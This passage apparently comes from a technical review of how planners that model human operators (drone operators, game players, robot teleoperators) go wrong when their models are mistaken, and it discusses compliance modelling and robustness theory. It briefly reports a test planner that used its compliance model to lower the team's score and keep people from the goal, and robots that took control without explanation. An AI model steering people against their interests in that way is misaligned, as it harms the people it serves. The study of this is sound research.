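Suppose fog reduces an alert drone operator's success rate to 0.5 and the automation's to 0.2. The planner's model includes fatigue but not fog. Even after a run of good photographs, the planner responds to a single bad one by resting the operator for three tasks. Over those tasks the automation takes 0.6 good photographs on average, while the operator would have taken 1.5. The automation's failures are a sign of fog, but the planner ignores them because, in its model, they are not evidence about the operator.

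The remedy is to include task difficulty in the visible state, with separate success probabilities for clear and foggy conditions. A bad photograph in fog would then be weaker evidence of fatigue. The Angry Birds model does this only partly, because it includes how many birds and pigs remain but not whether a wall protects the pig. A miss at a difficult target can therefore look like a lack of skill.

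An unrealistic state can still be useful. Asmar and Kochenderfer tested their planner with an adviser that did not fit the quality scale at all. The planner had to chase a moving target in a game, and the adviser spoke only when the target was near certain walls, and then only named a direction. The planner treated this advice as if it came from an adviser on the scale, yet it averaged −7.35 points, compared with −10.77 without advice. The wrong model was good enough because it captured the tendency of the suggestions to point the right way.

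### People who respond to the planner

The fourth kind of error arises only once the planner is in use. Designers usually fit the operator model to people who follow a fixed schedule or choose their own tasks, and the same people may behave differently when a planner assigns the tasks.

Part of the change may be temporary. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) studied people who controlled two robot arms with an active assistant. Operators who do not notice that control has shifted may struggle against the assistant and tense opposing muscles until they adapt. A planner with only alert and tired states could mistake this adjustment for fatigue and take control again, causing another shift. Frequent model updates can add to the problem by making the system less predictable, a risk noted in *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation*.

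Operators may also learn how the planner works. A drone operator who wants a break could discover that one bad photograph leads to three tasks of rest. Bad photographs would then partly reflect the wish for a break, and the fitted probabilities would no longer be correct. An operator who enjoys the work, or earns a bonus for it, might instead hide fatigue for as long as possible.

A person can resist the planner's decision, so it may not take effect. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) treats the person's willingness to comply as the hidden state. In the study's game, a person steers a robot across a frozen lake with holes and hidden slippery squares. The person recognises slippery squares with 90% accuracy in clear areas but 40% in fog, while the robot's accuracy is 75% in both. The robot can carry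 out the person's move, block it or replace it with its own, and the person can then accept or oppose the robot's choice.

In the first experiment, the robot always used the same rule to decide when to intervene, but varied how it did so. In data from 29 people, teams scored highest when the robot took control. Yet most people ranked taking control without an explanation last, and most preferred a robot that blocked the move and explained why. Explanations did not significantly improve the scores. A planner that maximised only the score would therefore choose a style that people dislike. Natarajan and colleagues warn that people might eventually stop using the system.

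The adaptive planner estimates each person's probability of complying, using a method that in its simplest form works like a running count. If the planner starts with one imaginary acceptance and one imaginary refusal, and the person then accepts three of four interventions, the estimate is 4/6, or 0.67. The planner uses these estimates in a tree search to predict how the person will respond to each intervention. In simulations, it beat both the fixed rules and a tree search without a model of the person, including when the simulated users' compliance changed during the game.

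A second experiment with 25 people compared the adaptive planner with a fixed rule. Teams scored significantly higher with the adaptive planner, and 68% of participants liked it best. The researchers also included a version that used the same method to lower the team's score, and it kept people from the goal. A good model of compliance makes a planner more effective at whatever its designers reward, whether or not that helps the person.

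The human experiment does not isolate the benefit of modelling compliance, because the adaptive planner also looked further ahead than the fixed rule. Natarajan and colleagues tested the tree search without a compliance model only in simulation. Each person played just two rounds per policy, too few to show how people respond after weeks with the same planner.

### When a wrong starting belief is forgotten

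Theoretical results are most reassuring for wrong starting beliefs, because new observations can outweigh them. One requirement in the review by Kara and Yüksel is that the starting belief does not rule out the truth. In Angry Birds, a planner that starts with a 1% probability that the player is skilled can correct itself after enough good shots. If that probability starts at zero, it stays there however well the player shoots, because Bayes' rule multiplies it by the evidence and skill does not change during the game.

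The observations also have to distinguish the states. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) measures how well they do this by comparing the difference between two beliefs with the difference between the observations they predict. While the drone operator works, two beliefs that differ by 0.1 predict chances of a bad photograph that differ by 0.06, a ratio of 0.6. If the ratio stays above a fixed positive number at every step, the effect of a wrong starting belief shrinks exponentially on average.

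While the automation works, the ratio is zero and this guarantee does not apply. During that time, only the assumed chance of recovery reduces the error, so the error can last indefinitely if the planner starts with the wrong belief and assumes no recovery.

### Wrong models in theory

A wrong model is a harder problem than a wrong starting belief, because the planner uses the model both to choose its policy and to update its belief. *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (2025) derives separate guarantees for a planner that chooses its policy using the wrong model but updates its belief correctly, and for one that uses the wrong model for both. The second case applies to real planners, since nobody can give them the true model.

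With a finite number of operator conditions, actions and observations, a planner's policy eventually becomes nearly optimal as its estimated probabilities approach the true ones. Kara and Yüksel report that when states or actions vary continuously, policies can remain poor even as the estimates approach the true probabilities for each state and action. To rule this out, the estimates must also converge along sequences of nearby states and actions.

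That result assumes that the model's structure matches the real operator. More data on the operator whose success rate is always 70% would not help a planner whose model fixes the rates at 90% and 30%. More data from people working to a fixed schedule also would not show how they behave once a planner assigns their tasks.

Designers can also ask how much error in the operator model is acceptable. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) calculates how far the observation probabilities can differ from the assumed ones before a given policy falls below a required level of performance. For the drone, this calculation could show how often someone could misgrade the photographs before the planner did worse than the automation alone. The analysis changes only the observation model, so designers would have to test errors in the recovery rate separately, with simulated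 operators who recover faster or slower than the planner assumes.
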